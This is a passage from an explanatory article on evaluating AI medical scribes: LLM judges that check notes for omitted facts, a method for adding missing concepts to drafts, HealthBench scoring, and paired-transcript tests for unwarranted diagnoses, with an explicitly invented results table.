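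Software that rewrites prompts and keeps the best version did no better. One rewritten prompt gained 5.2 percentage points on the 20 consultations used to select it, then did 2.3 points worse than the original on 47 new ones. A clinic that adjusts a prompt until it scores well on a small test set could easily make the same mistake.

Listing the facts first and then checking the note for each one worked. In one method, a model extracts facts from the transcript without seeing the note, and another step removes weak facts and grades the importance of the rest. The judge then checks whether the note contains each fact. If a critical fact is missing, the method flags the note and identifies the missing fact. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones.

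The prompt-rewriting software had also produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts and check them one by one, but the judge had to answer without reasoning first. When Fox and colleagues let it reason before answering, the judge flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of complete ones using the same prompt, at about a tenth of the cost. However, it returns only a score, so the signer has to work out what is missing.

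More reasoning doesn't explain the whole improvement. An ordinary judge with extra room to reason scored the faulty note lower in 67% of omission pairs, up from 57%, while the simplest version of the list-and-check method reached 79%. The method resembles the way the researchers built their test, which might have given it an advantage, but a cruder method with its own prompts and list of facts reached 80% on the same pairs. A physician, who was one of the paper's authors, also agreed with the list-and-check method on all ten notes where it and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which method had produced which verdict.

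Both methods still miss most omissions. They do worst when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note, for example when the examination section omits a finding that the diagnosis relies on. The rewritten prompt caught 7% of these cases, and the list-and-check method caught none.

The experiment also suggests that weighting each fact by its importance would improve a training reward. Jhaveri and colleagues already had their grader list and check facts, but they averaged the results. In Fox and colleagues' test, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. A model trained on that average is penalized as little for leaving out a penicillin allergy as for leaving out a minor detail.

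### Adding what the draft left out

A clinic that buys its AI scribe usually can't retrain it, but it can revise the drafts. In a method that Hossain and colleagues published in September 2026, a language model first turns the transcript into a graph of medical concepts, each linked to the passages that mention it. The model then lists the concepts in the finished draft. Software compares the graph with the list by wording and meaning, then makes a checklist of the concepts missing from the draft, quoting up to two passages for each. Finally, a language model must add a short sentence to the draft for every item that the quoted passages support.

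For every model tested, the revised notes contained more of the claims in clinicians' own notes. The gain was 1.7 to 7.1 percentage points on the rehabilitation sessions and 2.0 to 5.8 on the simulated consultations. Giving the model the checklist worked better than giving it the whole transcript and telling it to add what was missing.

Hossain and colleagues report that the improvement was about one recovered claim per note. To achieve this, three of the models added an average of 22 to 50 claims to each rehabilitation note. The therapists wrote only about one word for every thirteen spoken, so most of the additions were things they had chosen not to record. Another language model found support in the transcripts for 75.0% of the 4,703 added claims. The remaining quarter, about nine per note on average, may be invented, or the checker may have missed the evidence.

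A therapist who must read dozens of extra sentences to find one useful claim may stop reading carefully. It would be safer to show the checklist beside the draft, limit it to important items and let her choose from them. The quoted passages would help her check each item. The method removes the citations from the finished note before scoring it, but a clinic should keep them.

The method also made little difference to claims that the transcript didn't support, such as how well a patient walked. Hossain and colleagues suggest using video or sensors for those, but asking the therapist would be cheaper.

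### Scores for tasks with missing information

General health benchmarks can test how well a model handles missing information. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model grades whether an answer meets it. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. HealthBench divides its health-data tasks into those with enough information and those without. When a task lacks information, the criteria can give points for asking for it and deduct points for making it up.

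Drafts with different errors can get the same total score. Suppose a note-writing task gives 5 points for each of three facts and 5 for asking about a missing examination result, and subtracts 5 for inventing one. A draft with all three facts and an invented result scores 10 out of 20, as does a draft with one fact and the right question. A clinic that sees only "50%" can't tell whether its scribe would invent a result or leave out facts.

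### A test with paired transcripts

A clinic can separate these faults with pairs of transcripts that differ in one cue. In one pair, the doctor asks about metformin and the patient says her stomach has settled. She adds in the first transcript that her morning sugars are better than in the spring, and in the second that her energy is better. Under the specification, the draft from the first transcript should record type 2 diabetes as a marked inference. The draft from the second should have a placeholder for the diagnosis, because metformin has several uses and better energy doesn't show which one applies.

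Other pairs should test statements the model is never allowed to infer. In one version a doctor says "your chest sounds clear", and in the other she says "we'll listen to your chest if it gets worse". Only the first supports recording that she examined the patient's chest.

Writing the pairs takes care because a conversation often contains the same clue twice. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact from a note, 44% of their attempts failed, mostly because the fact remained in some form or the note no longer read naturally. In the metformin pair, a later remark about diabetic eye screening would reveal the diabetes even in the version that doesn't mention sugars. Several clinicians should read the transcripts, each seeing only one version of a pair, and the clinic should keep only the pairs on which nearly all of them agree.

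Suppose a clinic has 100 diagnosis pairs and tests two scribes on all 200 transcripts. It counts three faults separately: an inference that the transcript doesn't warrant, a warranted inference that is missing, and a warranted inference with no mark or the wrong one. The results, which are invented, could look like this:

| | Eager scribe | Cautious scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Inference warranted: correct and marked | 90 | 62 |
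| Inference warranted: missing | 2 | 34 |
| Inference warranted: mark missing or wrong | 8 | 4 |
| Inference not warranted: placeholder | 70 | 98 |
| Inference not warranted: diagnosis written anyway | 30 | 2 |
| Correct drafts out of 200 | 160 | 160 |

Both scribes are right 80% of the time. The eager one writes a diagnosis for 30 of the 100 transcripts that don't support one, while the cautious one misses about a third of the diagnoses it should have offered.

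Which scribe is better depends on how serious each fault is. If an unwarranted diagnosis is three times as bad as any other fault, the eager scribe gets 30 × 3 + 2 + 8 = 100 penalty points and the cautious one gets 2 × 3 + 34 + 4 = 44. If a missing diagnosis counts triple instead, the eager scribe gets 44 and the cautious one 108. The clinic should set these weights before it sees the results, or it may choose weights that favour the product it already likes.

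The clinic should also report the share of pairs in which both drafts are correct, because a scribe can ignore the evidence and still get half of the 200 drafts right. It could do so by always writing the diagnosis with a mark or by always leaving a placeholder, but either way it would get one draft wrong in every pair.

Software can check most of the marks by looking for the brackets. An LLM judge can check the rest if the question is narrow. The experiments with omissions suggest that "Does this draft state that the patient has type 2 diabetes?" is much easier to answer reliably than "Is anything missing?" The clinic should withhold some pairs from whoever writes the prompt, and rerun the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

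A hundred pairs are enough to tell these two scribes apart, but not to show that a rare, serious fault never happens. If a scribe invents no examinations in 100 drafts, the true rate of invented examinations could still be about 3%, by a standard rule that divides three by the number of drafts. In a hospital that signs 10,000 notes a month, that would be 300 invented examinations a month. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 drafts with no invented examinations.
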